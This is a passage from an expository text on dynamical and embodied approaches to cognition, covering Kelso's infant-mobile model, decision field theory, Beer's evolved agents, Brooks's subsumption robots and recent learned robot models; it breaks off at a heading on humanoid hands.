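The parameter a measures how strongly the mobile's movement excites the baby, and k measures how quickly the excitement fades. As a rough simplification, suppose that y² averages a constant c times F when movements are small. Then dF/dt = (ac − k)F, so the force F shrinks if a is below k/c and grows if a is above it. F stops growing when the baby and the mobile approach resonance, the rhythm at which kicks move the mobile most. When the experimenter unties the ribbon and the mobile hangs still, F decays as e^(−kt), so the baby keeps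 kicking for a while, as real babies did.

Reproducing a rise in kicking is a weak test of the theory, since ordinary reinforcement predicts one too. Kelso complained that no study he knew of had recorded how the mobile moved, so nobody could examine the coupling between baby and mobile that the theory depends on. In 2023, Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Kelso used motion capture to track both the mobile and a small group of babies aged three to four months, before, during and after each baby's foot was tethered to the mobile. They also looked for sudden jumps in each baby's rate of movement.

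Some babies showed an abrupt change, but others followed different patterns. The researchers concluded that agency *can* emerge suddenly, and that babies' pauses matter as well as their kicks. A baby who stops kicking can find out whether the mobile stops too. This looks more like testing a hypothesis than like the runaway excitement in the 2016 equation, which has no term for such pauses.

Even an abrupt jump would not reveal what the baby experiences. A simple learning program could also change its behaviour suddenly once its estimate of the effect of kicking passed a threshold. Kelso's equations predict additional signs, such as greater variability and slower recovery from disturbances near the transition, as in the finger studies. Finding those signs would be evidence of a loss of stability, but the claim that the baby has a realisation at the same time would still be an interpretation.

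Kelso denied that a robot running the model would be an agent, because robots are not alive and have no experiences. His position is consistent, but it means the equations are not sufficient for agency. They also assume what the baby enjoys. They contain no goal of moving the mobile, but the parameter *a* determines whether kicking escalates, and a baby indifferent to the mobile would have a low *a*. Kelso mentions that two-day-old babies will suck more to hear their own mother's voice than another woman's, and accepts that making some things happen matters more than making others happen. The theory explains how a liking can turn into purposeful action, but leaves the origin of the liking to evolution and earlier experience.

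### How a preference builds up

*Decision field theory*, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, concerns how adults choose under uncertainty. Despite its name, it does not use the field equation above. Its central quantity, the preference state P, is positive when a person leans towards one option and negative when they lean towards the other. As the person's attention moves among the possible consequences, each one pushes P up or down, and the person chooses when P reaches a threshold, θ or −θ.

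Suppose a trader must choose between an umbrella stall and an ice-cream stall for tomorrow, and thinks rain and sun equally likely. Thinking about rain pushes P up by 1.1, and thinking about sun pushes it down by 0.9. If attention goes to each half the time, the average push, or drift, is 0.1 in favour of umbrellas, and the noise around that average has a standard deviation of 1. If P moves continuously with drift d and noise σ, starts at zero and does not leak away, the chance of choosing the better option is

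1 / (1 + e^(−2dθ/σ²))

The average time to decide is (θ/d) tanh(dθ/σ²). The last column below gives the chance of choosing umbrellas if the trader starts at −3, for instance because of a habit of selling ice cream.

| Threshold θ | Better option chosen | Average time | Better option chosen, starting at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 23 | 38% |
| 10 | 88% | 76 | 77% |
| 20 | 98% | 193 | 97% |

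A low threshold represents haste. The unbiased trader makes worse choices when hurried. The habitual ice-cream seller's choice reverses, usually from ice cream in a hurry to umbrellas with more time, although the value of each outcome stays the same.

In the full theory, P can also leak at a rate s. The average push is then d − sP, which draws P towards an attractor at d/s that the version in the table lacks. With d = 0.1 and s = 0.05, P fluctuates around 2, and only noise can carry it to a threshold of 5.

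On this theory, a person forms a preference during the decision rather than looking it up, and the preference depends on where attention happens to go and how long the person deliberates. Busemeyer and Townsend used the theory to explain why preferences reverse under time pressure and why people take longer to choose between two bad options than between two good ones. They also used it to explain why many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then ask a higher price to sell the second bet. The choice and the price should agree if both came from the same stored values.

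The theory still relies on stored values at a lower level. The trader's preference between stalls is new, but the figures of 1.1 and 0.9 come from what each outcome is already worth to the trader. The probability of attending to each outcome and the threshold are also fixed in advance. So the theory supports the claim that people construct preferences between options, but it does much less to explain where their basic values come from.

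A computational model could account for nearly all of this. The trader's deliberation amounts to a short program that picks a type of weather at random, adds its number to a total, and repeats until the total passes a limit. In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a statistical test of this form to decide between two hypotheses as evidence comes in. For given error rates, it needs fewer observations on average than any other test. Described this way, the drift towards a threshold is a sensible calculation about uncertain evidence, and the equation gives its speed and accuracy.

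Some computational models rely even less on stored values than decision field theory does. In 2006 Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed that people judge a sum of money by comparing it with other sums that come to mind and counting how often it is larger. A prize of £50 is larger than three of the four amounts £5, £10, £20 and £100, but larger than only one of £20, £80, £100 and £200. The prize has no fixed worth in this account, and the procedure uses only discrete comparisons and a count.

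Van Gelder could answer that decision field theory is still dynamical in his sense because, unlike in theories that only rank the options, P's distance from the threshold affects what happens next. But choices and decision times can hardly show whether P is a continuous quantity in the brain or a number that some process updates in very small steps. They are evidence against the idea that the mind reads its preferences from a finished list, but a symbol system could also work in other ways.

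## Simulated agents: Beer's evolved nervous systems

The studies of fingers, infants and choices fitted equations to behaviour, but nobody could inspect every nerve cell behind it. Randall Beer avoided this problem by studying agents that exist only in a computer, where a researcher can record every quantity, cut any connection and repeat any event exactly.

Beer's framework, *situated embodied dynamics*, treats the nervous system, the body and the environment as three coupled dynamical systems. Behaviour is a trajectory of the whole coupled system, not of the nervous system alone. Beer looks for "minimally cognitive" behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises questions that interest cognitive scientists. He compares his models to Galileo's frictionless planes, which were unrealistic but revealed a principle of motion that friction hides.

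### A neuron that remembers a push

Beer builds the nervous systems from *continuous-time recurrent neural networks*. Each neuron i has a state sᵢ that changes according to

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The term −sᵢ makes activity decay, and the time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The sum adds the signals from the other neurons and the neuron itself, each multiplied by a weight w. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any state into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θ sets how easily a neuron switches on, the gain g sets how sharply it switches, and I is sensory input.

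The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes this kind of network as the canonical form for neural computation in continuous time. A large enough one can approximate the behaviour of any smooth dynamical system over a limited period, so Beer assumes very little about how an agent works inside by choosing it.

Consider a single neuron that excites itself with weight 6, and has a bias of −3 and a gain of 1. If time is measured in units of τ, then

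ds/dt = −s + 6σ(s − 3) + I

With no input, s stops changing at about 0.42, 3 and 5.58. Near 3, a small increase in s raises the self-excitation by 1.5 times that increase, which outweighs the leak, so s moves away from 3. Near 0.42 and 5.58, the self-excitation rises by only 0.39 times the increase, so s returns to the value it started from. The neuron therefore has two attractors, like the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + h.

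If s starts at 0.42 and receives an input of 1, it begins to climb, because the lower attractor exists only while the input is below about 0.415. It passes 3 after about 3.6 time units. If the input stops before then, s falls back to 0.42. If the input stops later, s continues to 5.58 and stays there until a strong enough negative input brings it down.

The neuron's state now depends on a push that has ended, although nobody gave the neuron a symbol for it. Beer argues that an agent needs only this kind of internal state to do more than react to its present surroundings. Every physical system has internal state, so few people would want to call all of it representation.

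### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Beer's most thorough analysis, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), is of a single agent. The agent has a round body 30 units wide and moves left or right along the ground while one object at a time falls towards it. The object is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30 units. The agent should end up under circles and away from diamonds.

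The agent's eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input that grows as the object gets closer. The seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which also connect to one another and to themselves. The interneurons drive two motor neurons, and the difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's speed. The left and right halves of the network mirror each other, which leaves 47 numbers to choose.

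A *genetic algorithm* chose them. Such a program starts with a population of random networks, scores each one, and makes slightly altered copies of the better ones, generation after generation. Beer's scoring function took the average of p over 24 trials, where

p = 1 − |d| for a circle and p = |d| for a diamond

Here d is the final horizontal distance between agent and object, scaled so that scores run from 0 to 1. Beer wrote this function, although nobody wrote the network's weights. It defines success as explicitly as any goal typed into Shakey, but the finished network does not contain or use the formula.

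Beer ran 14 evolutionary experiments with slightly different set-ups, and seven of them produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent took 80 generations to evolve. It scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. Its few failures include every trial in which a diamond drops from exactly above it, when it catches the diamond instead of avoiding it. Body, network and object are then perfectly symmetrical, so nothing can start the agent moving to one side.

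Beer tested the agent on shapes between a circle and a diamond, none of which it had encountered during evolution. The agent caught shapes up to about 30% of the way from circle to diamond and avoided most of the rest. It was best at telling apart shapes on opposite sides of that boundary, which is the usual sign of *categorical perception*, the sorting of a continuous range of stimuli into separate classes.

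The agent distinguished circles from diamonds by their width. A diamond with sides of 30 is 42.4 units wide, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33, whatever the shape. Paul Fitzpatrick found the same thing after evolving new agents to Beer's specifications for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fitzpatrick reports in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* that Beer had earlier speculated that the agents might distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones, but Fitzpatrick's agent treated a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond and a diamond 30 units wide as a circle. The scoring function rewarded catching circles, but catching narrow objects earned the same score in the world where the agents evolved.

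### When the agent decides

The agent first centres itself under any object, then scans back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, the scans shrink until the agent stops. Under a diamond, the agent eventually moves away and does not come back.

To find out when the agent commits to a decision, Beer swapped the falling object for the other shape at different moments. If the agent had already decided, the swap should make no difference. For a circle, the agent was uncommitted while it first centred itself and largely committed during the first scan. In the later scans it was uncommitted again, except at the points where it reversed direction. The commitment lasted only near the end, when the movement was almost complete. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to speak of a decision before the behaviour that expresses it. In decision field theory, by contrast, a decision also takes time but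 ends at a definite moment, when preference reaches a threshold.

In the same test, by contrast, Fitzpatrick's agent responded to a new shape only if the swap came early enough. After that, it ignored the change even with the object in full view. Fitzpatrick also gave each of the agent's five interneurons a brief artificial kick. Kicks to two of them could reverse the outcome, but only during a limited period that roughly matched the one found by swapping shapes. This agent has something much more like a moment of decision, so the task does not require the drawn-out decision seen in Beer's best agent.

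In his 2004 commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark also questioned the test, observing that it counts something as a decision only if it is irreversible. People often decide firmly and then change their minds, sometimes without learning anything new, and it seems wrong to say that they had not decided the first time.

### From behaviour down to neurons

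Beer first analyzed the whole coupled system, which has 16 variables, one for each neuron and two for the object's position relative to the agent. The system has no attractor, because the object is always falling, and each trial ends before anything settles. Beer plotted many trials together and found that their paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right. The bundles cross several times as the agent scans. If they merge at a crossing, the agent catches the object.

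Widening the object shifts the crossings, so that the bundles merge at an earlier crossing or miss each other. This explained an odd test result, that the agent often caught a second range of shapes close to a full diamond. It also implied that the agent should catch certain diamonds much wider than any it had encountered. Beer tested such diamonds and found that the agent caught them in two further ranges of width, one from about 48 to 54 units and another starting at about 59.

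Beer next analysed the agent separately from its environment. He held an object still at each point in the agent's view and calculated the speed the network would eventually settle on. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops.

During a real trial the agent never quite matches the map, because its neurons take time to respond. A neuron with no connections follows τ ds/dt = −s + I, where s is its state, I its input and τ its time constant. If the input rises steadily by 1 unit per second, the state eventually lags it by τ units, which is 0.1 units when τ is 0.1 seconds and 2 units when τ is 2 seconds. In Beer's agent this lag carries the body past the object before it turns back as the map predicts, which produces scanning. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, performance fell sharply.

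A circle ends up in the central region when too little lag remains to carry the agent out again. A diamond covers more rays than a circle at the same height, so the regions that drive the agent away are larger and begin high enough to push it aside before it can reach the centre.

Beer traced the map to particular neurons. Interneuron 9 produces the scans in one direction. On the last scan under a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts off interneuron 9 early, which stops the agent. Beer predicted that briefly cutting the connection from 12 to 9 at that moment would make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle, and it did. By contrast, removing interneuron 10 lowered the score on circles only from 95% to 89% and barely affected the score on diamonds.

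These predictions are the strongest part of the study. Beer derived them from the analysis and then tested them by changing the object or the network, so the account does more than redescribe the agent's movements. He also breaks the system into parts at the middle and lower levels of the account and explains what each part contributes, which fits Zednik's view that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms.

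### Holding a moving world still

The map of speeds treats the object as stationary, although objects in the task never stop falling. In 2022 the philosophers Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen argued that holding a changing quantity fixed in this way is essential to dynamical explanation and that philosophers had overlooked it. Van Gelder does the same in his treatment of Watt's governor, where the equation for the arms takes the engine's speed as fixed, although on a working engine the speed varies as the arms move the valve.

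Beer and Paul Williams call the method a *quasistatic approximation*. The researcher freezes the inputs, works out where the system would settle, and repeats this for many inputs. The actual behaviour then appears as movement toward attractors that keep shifting. The method is most accurate when the agent responds much faster than its surroundings change. Beer's agent doesn't respond that quickly, so he had to analyse the lag separately.

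Weinberger and Allen criticized the inference, which van Gelder drew for the governor, that a system has no real steps or divisions if its equations are smooth and its parts influence one another continuously. They did not dispute Beer's results. Choosing what to freeze already divides the system. Whether that division is a good one depends on the system and the task, and smooth equations do not settle it.

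One of their examples is an agent that Beer evolved with Phattanasri and Hillel Chiel in 2007. It had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and to relearn this whenever the experimenters reversed the rule. The simplest successful network had three neurons. The researchers recorded its state just after each smell and each reward or punishment, and the states fell into separate clusters. They linked the clusters into a *finite state machine*, a diagram of discrete states and the signals that switch between them, with one cycle for each version of the rule.

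They warned that the machine only summarised the network's normal operation. Weinberger and Allen replied, in effect, that it is a good summary because the clusters reflect how the network moves between its attractors. Van Gelder's hypothesis concerns whether a system is quantitative at the highest relevant level. It is hard to say which level that is for this agent, because the equations explain how it learns while the diagram shows what it has learned.

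### Does the agent represent anything?

Beer looked for internal states in the circle-catching agent that stand for circles, corners or width, and found none. The interneurons are active at several points in both kinds of trial, and their effect depends on what the body and the object are doing at the time. In Beer's view, the agent comes to distinguish a circle from a diamond over the course of its encounter with the object, not through the network alone.

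A correlation between an agent's internal activity and a feature of an object is not enough to show that the agent represents that feature. Fitzpatrick found that the activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, as one would expect when every sensor feeds every interneuron. Beer reserves the word "representation" for internal states that an observer can interpret individually and that function as stand-ins for something. This standard is stricter than Bechtel's and has the advantage that an agent can fail to meet it.

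The task may have been too easy to require representations. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, evolved agents for a similar task and also found no representations. But agents with no internal state at all could do well on it, so the result was weak evidence against representations. When a simple change made the task harder, the agents' internal states did qualify as representations, in that they stood in for something. Beer had already partly conceded this limit of his own task, because the object never leaves the agent's view. Beer's study shows that an agent can sort objects into categories without symbols for the categories. It gives little reason to expect that an agent could deal with something absent without symbols.

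Clark's main objection was that Beer's agent cannot know it is making a mistake. One small network does all its judging and moving, so its behaviour is the only evidence of its judgement. People, by contrast, sometimes flush despite understanding a "Do Not Flush" sign, and know at once that they have done wrong. A child playing Beer's task as a video game might also move the wrong way and realise it too late to stop.

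Clark suspected that treating neural, bodily and environmental variables alike would hide this distinction. He thought that some influences affect action through what a person thinks or remembers, and that describing these may require talk of content. He did not claim that neurons are special, since people can also keep track of a goal on their fingers or on paper. A dynamicist could build an agent with one network for judging and another for moving, but to say that the first was right and the second wrong, they would have to say what the first network's state was about. Clark admitted that he might seem to be changing the standard the theory has to meet, but his standard is reasonable if the theory is meant to cover human thought.

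### Two descriptions of one agent

In 2015 Beer and Williams analysed an agent whose task does depend on something absent. The agent watches one object fall, and after that object has gone it must catch or avoid a second one, depending on which of the two is larger. They studied the agent with both dynamical systems theory and information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

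The informational analysis used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the first object is equally likely to be small or large. A neuron whose state always distinguishes the two carries 1 bit about size. If its state indicates the wrong size one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. Beer and Williams calculated mutual information at each moment to trace which neurons held information about the first object after it had gone.

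The dynamical analysis showed how the agent used the comparison. Early in the second object's fall, the network heads towards a single attractor whatever the objects' sizes. Later, a bifurcation occurs, and the paths for catching and avoiding separate towards two attractors. One neuron's information about relative size peaks around the time the paths are furthest apart.

The two methods answer different questions. A path through state space describes one trial, while mutual information is a property of many trials together, so neither is a simplified version of the other. In the talk abstract *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer calls the two theories mathematical lenses and says the question should not be which approach is right, whereas van Gelder described a contest.

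A network can carry this kind of information without having symbols or being good at a task. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* found that a network's past revealed about as much about its future in random networks as in evolved ones, even though the random networks could not do the same kind of comparison. However, Beer and Williams's agent uses the stored information to make a later choice about an object that it compared with one no longer present. Bechtel would count that as representation, and this claim is much harder to dismiss than the same claim about the angle of a governor's arms.

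### How far small models go

Beer acknowledged that nobody can picture the full behaviour of a system with 16 variables. The analysis worked because the agent visits only a small part of its state space and a few well-chosen variables revealed the pattern there. The same may not hold for larger networks. Beer also noted that nobody had yet compared many successful agents on the task, as he and his colleagues had done for simulated walking.

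Evolving the agents can be difficult too. Fitzpatrick tried to remove the shortcut by giving circles and diamonds the same width, but the resulting agent, though right in the end, was not robust. Varying the sizes would have been a better test, but his computer and method couldn't handle it. Faster computers ease that problem, but they also make it easy to evolve networks that nobody can analyse.

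Beer defends his models as a way to clarify ideas, not to predict measurements on real animals. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that such models can also explain cognition. If an agent without internal representations produces a behaviour that researchers expected to need them, the researchers were wrong about what that behaviour requires. This is a good argument against claims that a behaviour needs representations, but it does not show how a particular animal manages the task.

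Recent work has made the models more physical. In Beer's networks, a connection is only a number, so the positions of the neurons have no effect. *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System* (Pak, Le Thien and Agostino, 2025) takes an existing model of a child on a swing and spreads its nervous system and body along a line, so that signals need time to travel. In the original model, strengthening the link from sensing to action takes the swing from rest to regular swinging and then to chaotic motion, in which it loops over the top. When activity could diffuse along the line, each change required a stronger link, and regular swinging survived sensory feedback that would otherwise have caused chaos. The motion also depended on where the sensors were relative to the point that drives the movement. The line greatly simplifies neural tissue. The researchers also set its properties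 by hand, so the model does not show whether evolution would find such an arrangement.

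## Robots built without central models: Brooks and after

Beer could freeze a falling object or cut a single connection because his agents existed only in a computer. Brooks worked mainly with physical machines, whose wheels slipped and whose sensors gave false readings. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) set out nine "dogmatic principles" for this work. One ruled out building a special environment for the robot, like the one Shakey's builders had made with painted blocks.

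### Avoid, wander, explore

A robot built on the sense-model-plan-act framework could do nothing until every part worked. Brooks divided the control system by behaviour instead. Each layer adds one kind of behaviour, and the builders finish and debug it before adding the next. Brooks called the design the *subsumption architecture* because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

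The layers consist of small modules, each a finite state machine with a little memory of its own. Modules send one another messages along fixed wires and share no memory. A wire from a higher layer can *inhibit* a lower module's output, which blocks its messages for a set time, or *suppress* a lower module's input, which replaces the usual message with a new one.

Brooks's first robot had three layers:

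- **Avoid.** Twelve sonars measure the distance to nearby things. One module treats each thing as a source of repulsion that weakens with the square of its distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large, another module drives the robot away. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead.
- **Wander.** About every ten seconds, a module picks a new heading. A steering module combines the heading with the repulsive forces and sends the result to the motors, suppressing the command from the layer below.
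- **Explore.** When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module blocks wandering and starts a search for a long stretch of free space. Another module then sends headings towards the far end, and these replace the random headings from the second layer.

Suppose the chosen heading pulls the robot forwards with a strength of 1, and a chair is 1.5 metres away, 45° to the left. The chair repels the robot with a strength of 1/1.5², or about 0.44, so the combined force points about 25° to the right of the heading. If the chair is 1 metre away at the same angle, the repulsion is 1 and the robot steers 67.5° to the right. If the chair is 1 metre straight ahead, the two forces cancel and the robot stops.

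Brooks's robot got stuck when faulty sonar readings led it to choose a goal behind a wall. It sat still until the idle timer in the third layer started a new search, which didn't require any module to identify the wall as the obstacle. The lower layers keep running while the higher ones control the robot, so a person who steps into its path still affects its steering. If a higher layer fails to produce a message in time, the lower layer's command takes effect.

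The robot spent a few hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room. With only the first layer running, it settled in open spaces, and two people could herd it through doorways. It hit nothing in those hours, though Brooks admitted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. The third layer's vision system was unfinished, so the robot used a sonar program instead.

This robot relied more on representation than Brooks's later writing suggests. Its third layer stored a goal as an angle and a distance, and added up the robot's movements to calculate how far the robot still had to go. Those numbers represented a place the robot had not reached. Brooks also planned higher layers that would build maps and reason about objects. His design had internal state, but no single model that every part consulted.

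### A walking robot and a can collector

*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a six-legged robot, better known as Genghis, that weighed about a kilogram. Brooks built its control network of 57 finite state machines in eight stages, without changing any earlier part.

Most of the walking comes from reflexes in each leg. A raised leg swings forwards and then comes down. Another machine adds up how far forward or back the six legs are and adjusts the legs on the ground until the total is zero. If three legs lift and swing 20° forwards, the other three must swing 20° back, which pushes the body forwards. The last machine needed for walking sets when each leg lifts. If it triggers three legs at once every 1.2 seconds, the robot walks with the alternating tripod gait common in insects. If it triggers one leg every 0.4 seconds, the legs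 lift in a ripple from back to front.

Later stages made Genghis steadier on rough ground. Brooks recorded the robot's pitch as it walked over a 5 cm obstacle. The standard deviation of the readings fell from 3.59 to 2.33 when he added machines that eased off a leg under heavy load, and to 1.92 when he added two more that corrected this reflex on steep tilts. The final stage used infrared sensors to detect a moving person and shortened the backward swing of the legs on that side. This turned the robot towards the person and let it follow someone who walked slowly, although no message to the legs referred to people or following.

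Brooks concluded that coherent behaviour can arise from many simple parts with very little central control. This is true of the reflexes and steering, but one central machine that he programmed sets the order in which the legs lift. The word "evolved" in his title refers to the additions he made step by step, whereas a genetic algorithm produced Beer's networks.

Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in the same laboratory, searched offices for soda cans and brought them home. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, Connell's report on the robot, describes more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 processors. Some behaviours coordinated through their effects on the world instead of through messages. For example, the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could give Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the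 can itself.

Herbert was impressive but unreliable. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports no record of it ever completing a whole can retrieval without a fault, and says that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat quotes the roboticist Hartley, who had tried the architecture and blamed its lack of modularity. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of everything above it. With 40 behaviours, there are 780 pairs that might conflict. Hartley also found that similar states of the world could call for different actions, as when a robot sees the same doorway on its way out to search and on its way home.

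### The claims of 1991

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, turned this way of building robots into a theory of intelligence. He proposed dividing an intelligent system into parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action, with no central system to receive descriptions of the world and issue commands. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, published the same year, he named the two main principles *situatedness* and *embodiment*. A situated robot deals with the world in front of it, not with a description of it. An embodied robot has a body, and its actions affect what it senses next.

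Brooks argued that early planning programs relied on their programmers for abstraction. Given that a person can sit or stand on a chair, one such program could work out how to reach some bananas. A camera image of a chair contains only colours, shadows and edges, seen from one angle, and neither of those facts. In his view, the programmers had done the hard part by deciding what mattered about the chair, and had left the program an easy search.

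Brooks also argued from the history of life. Single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard problems, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can do both. His argument about abstraction is strong, but this one is weaker, because evolution was not directed toward reasoning. The date at which reasoning appeared is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to build.

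### Bodies that walk by themselves

Brooks shifted work from a central planner to local reflexes, and a well-designed body can make some of those reflexes unnecessary. McGeer (1990) showed that certain two-legged machines, once started on a shallow slope, settle into a steady, rather human walk without motors or a controller.

A wheel with twelve spokes and no rim shows how this works. Suppose that all its weight is at the hub. As the wheel rolls downhill from one spoke to the next, it gains a fixed amount of energy G from the slope, and each impact removes a quarter of its energy of motion. If E is the energy just after an impact, the energy after the next one is

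0.75 (E + G)

The wheel's energy E stays the same from one step to the next when E = 3G, where G is the energy it gains from the slope on each step. If the wheel rolls faster, it loses more energy at each impact than it gains from the slope. Any difference from 3G shrinks by a quarter with each step, so less than 24% of it remains after five steps. Steady rolling is therefore an attractor, although no part of the wheel measures or stores its speed. A wheel that starts too slowly to get past its first spoke is outside the basin of attraction.

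Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001), in *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, described an unpowered 4.8 kg machine that walks down a 3.1° slope at 0.51 metres per second. Gravity supplies about 1.3 watts (4.8 × 9.81 × 0.51 × sin 3.1°).

Engineers compare walkers by their *cost of transport*, the energy used divided by weight times distance. It is about 0.05 for this machine. For a walking person it is about 0.2 counting the energy from food, and about 0.05 counting only the work the muscles do. For Honda's humanoid robot Asimo it was about 3.2. A 70 kg walker would need about 137 kilojoules to cover a kilometre at the human food-energy rate, and about 2,200 kilojoules at Asimo's rate.

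Passive walkers can't walk on level ground. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) presented three robots that can, using small motors in place of gravity. According to *They walk like men* in Machine Design, the Cornell University robot used about as much energy for its weight as a person does. The Cornell researchers said Honda's Asimo used more because it precisely controlled every joint at every moment. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* reports that the mechanical design of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology robot made controllers fairly easy to create, although the control problem was hard in theory.

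Robots based on passive dynamic walking are good evidence that what a controller has to do depends on the body it controls, but they are specialised. Bhounsule (2017), in *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, concluded that they are efficient but have shown limited stability, robustness and versatility. Asimo could climb stairs, which the Cornell robot could not. Like Watt's governor, a passive walker suits a task in which everything that matters is physically present.

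### Planning, concepts and absent things

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), printed directly after Brooks's own article. Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. But he argued that a creature without concepts is limited, because concepts make some kinds of perception, learning and control possible and others much easier. Taking precautions against a future danger, or following a new recipe, requires more than responding to the present scene. Rapaport's course notes on the dispute, *Brooks* (2003), likewise list memory, reasoning and learning by being told as abilities that require concepts, and therefore representations.

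In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio tried to say which tasks need representation. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or if the agent must respond to a property whose instances have nothing simple in common physically. Belonging to the Pope is such a property, since no sensor can detect it the way a sensor detects warmth. Clark and Toribio argued that Brooks's robots and Watt's governor do without representations because their tasks are not representation-hungry, so their success is little evidence about tasks that are.

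Brooks's laboratory had already partly answered the objection about things a robot cannot currently sense. Maja Matarić's robot Toto followed walls and assigned a separate behaviour to each landmark it found. When someone asked for a particular landmark, that landmark's behaviour sent a signal through neighbouring behaviours, and Toto used the signal to choose which way to go. The network of behaviours served as the map, without a central planner to read it. Lynn Andrea Stein then fed Toto's program simulated sensor readings derived from a floor plan, and the robot could then head for places it had never visited.

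Toto is a good answer to the charge that robots of this kind can't use maps. But it also supports Clark and Toribio's main point, since each of its behaviours stands for a place and guides the robot while that place is out of sight. Toto shows that such a stand-in doesn't have to belong to a central model or resemble a sentence. Neither robot bears on the other kind of representation-hungry problem.

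Other engineers put planning back into their robots. Gat illustrates the benefit of memory with a smooth wall, which can reflect sonar away from the robot and so disappear from its readings. A robot that remembers the wall will not drive into it. In the *three-layer architecture* that several groups developed around 1990, fast control loops keep almost no memory, a sequencer records what has happened, and a slower planner makes predictions.

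In 1998 Gat called this design the de facto standard. Stanley, the car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, also combined subsumption with deliberative planning, using 30 modules in six layers, according to course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016). So Kirsh was largely right about scaling, at least for layers that people design by hand.

### Robots driven by learned models

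Robots of 2025 and 2026 increasingly learn from data how to act. A *vision-language-action model* typically begins as a network trained on images and text from the web. Its developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, often under a person's remote control. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", produces a short series of movements, and then repeats the process with new images.

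In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Nobody gave it a map of the home or a list of its objects. In November 2025 a successor, π*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In January 2026 the company Figure released Helix 02, which had a humanoid robot walk around a kitchen and unload and reload a dishwasher in about four minutes with no human intervention.

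These systems bear out Brooks's claim that a robot can act competently without an explicit, complete model of its surroundings. They also bear out his complaint about abstraction, because training now determines much of what programmers used to decide, such as which features of a chair matter.

Recent robots give little support to Brooks's stronger claim that intelligence can do without representation. π0.5 first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements that carry it out. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, can look up local recycling rules and sort rubbish accordingly. It uses language to handle "recyclable in this city", which is a representation-hungry property in Clark and Toribio's sense because cartons and cans look nothing alike and the rules vary by place.

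Some robots also use learned models of the world to plan. In June 2025 Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a network that learned from more than a million hours of video to predict what happens next. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and place objects by predicting the results of possible movements. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that succeeds at long enough tasks contains a model of its world, whether or not anyone built one in. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* that home robots will also need models of people's minds. To help somebody who has put a cup in a drawer by mistake, a robot must keep track of where the cup is and where the person wrongly believes it is.

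Brooks's views on how to organise and build a robot have fared worse. Helix 02 does have layers, but they resemble Gat's more than his. A large, slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one chooses movements, and a third adjusts the body about a thousand times a second to keep its balance. The upper networks guide the lower ones and do not override them. Brooks also expected engineers to start with something like an insect and work up to reasoning. The new robots do the reverse, since they get much of their general knowledge from text and pictures before they control a body. (What models trained only on text can tell us about bodies is a separate question.)

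The order of progress supports Brooks's view that sensing and moving were harder than many researchers had assumed. Computers could write fluent essays years before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. But this order also shows that progress in reasoning did not depend on solving sensing and moving first.

### Brooks on humanoid hands

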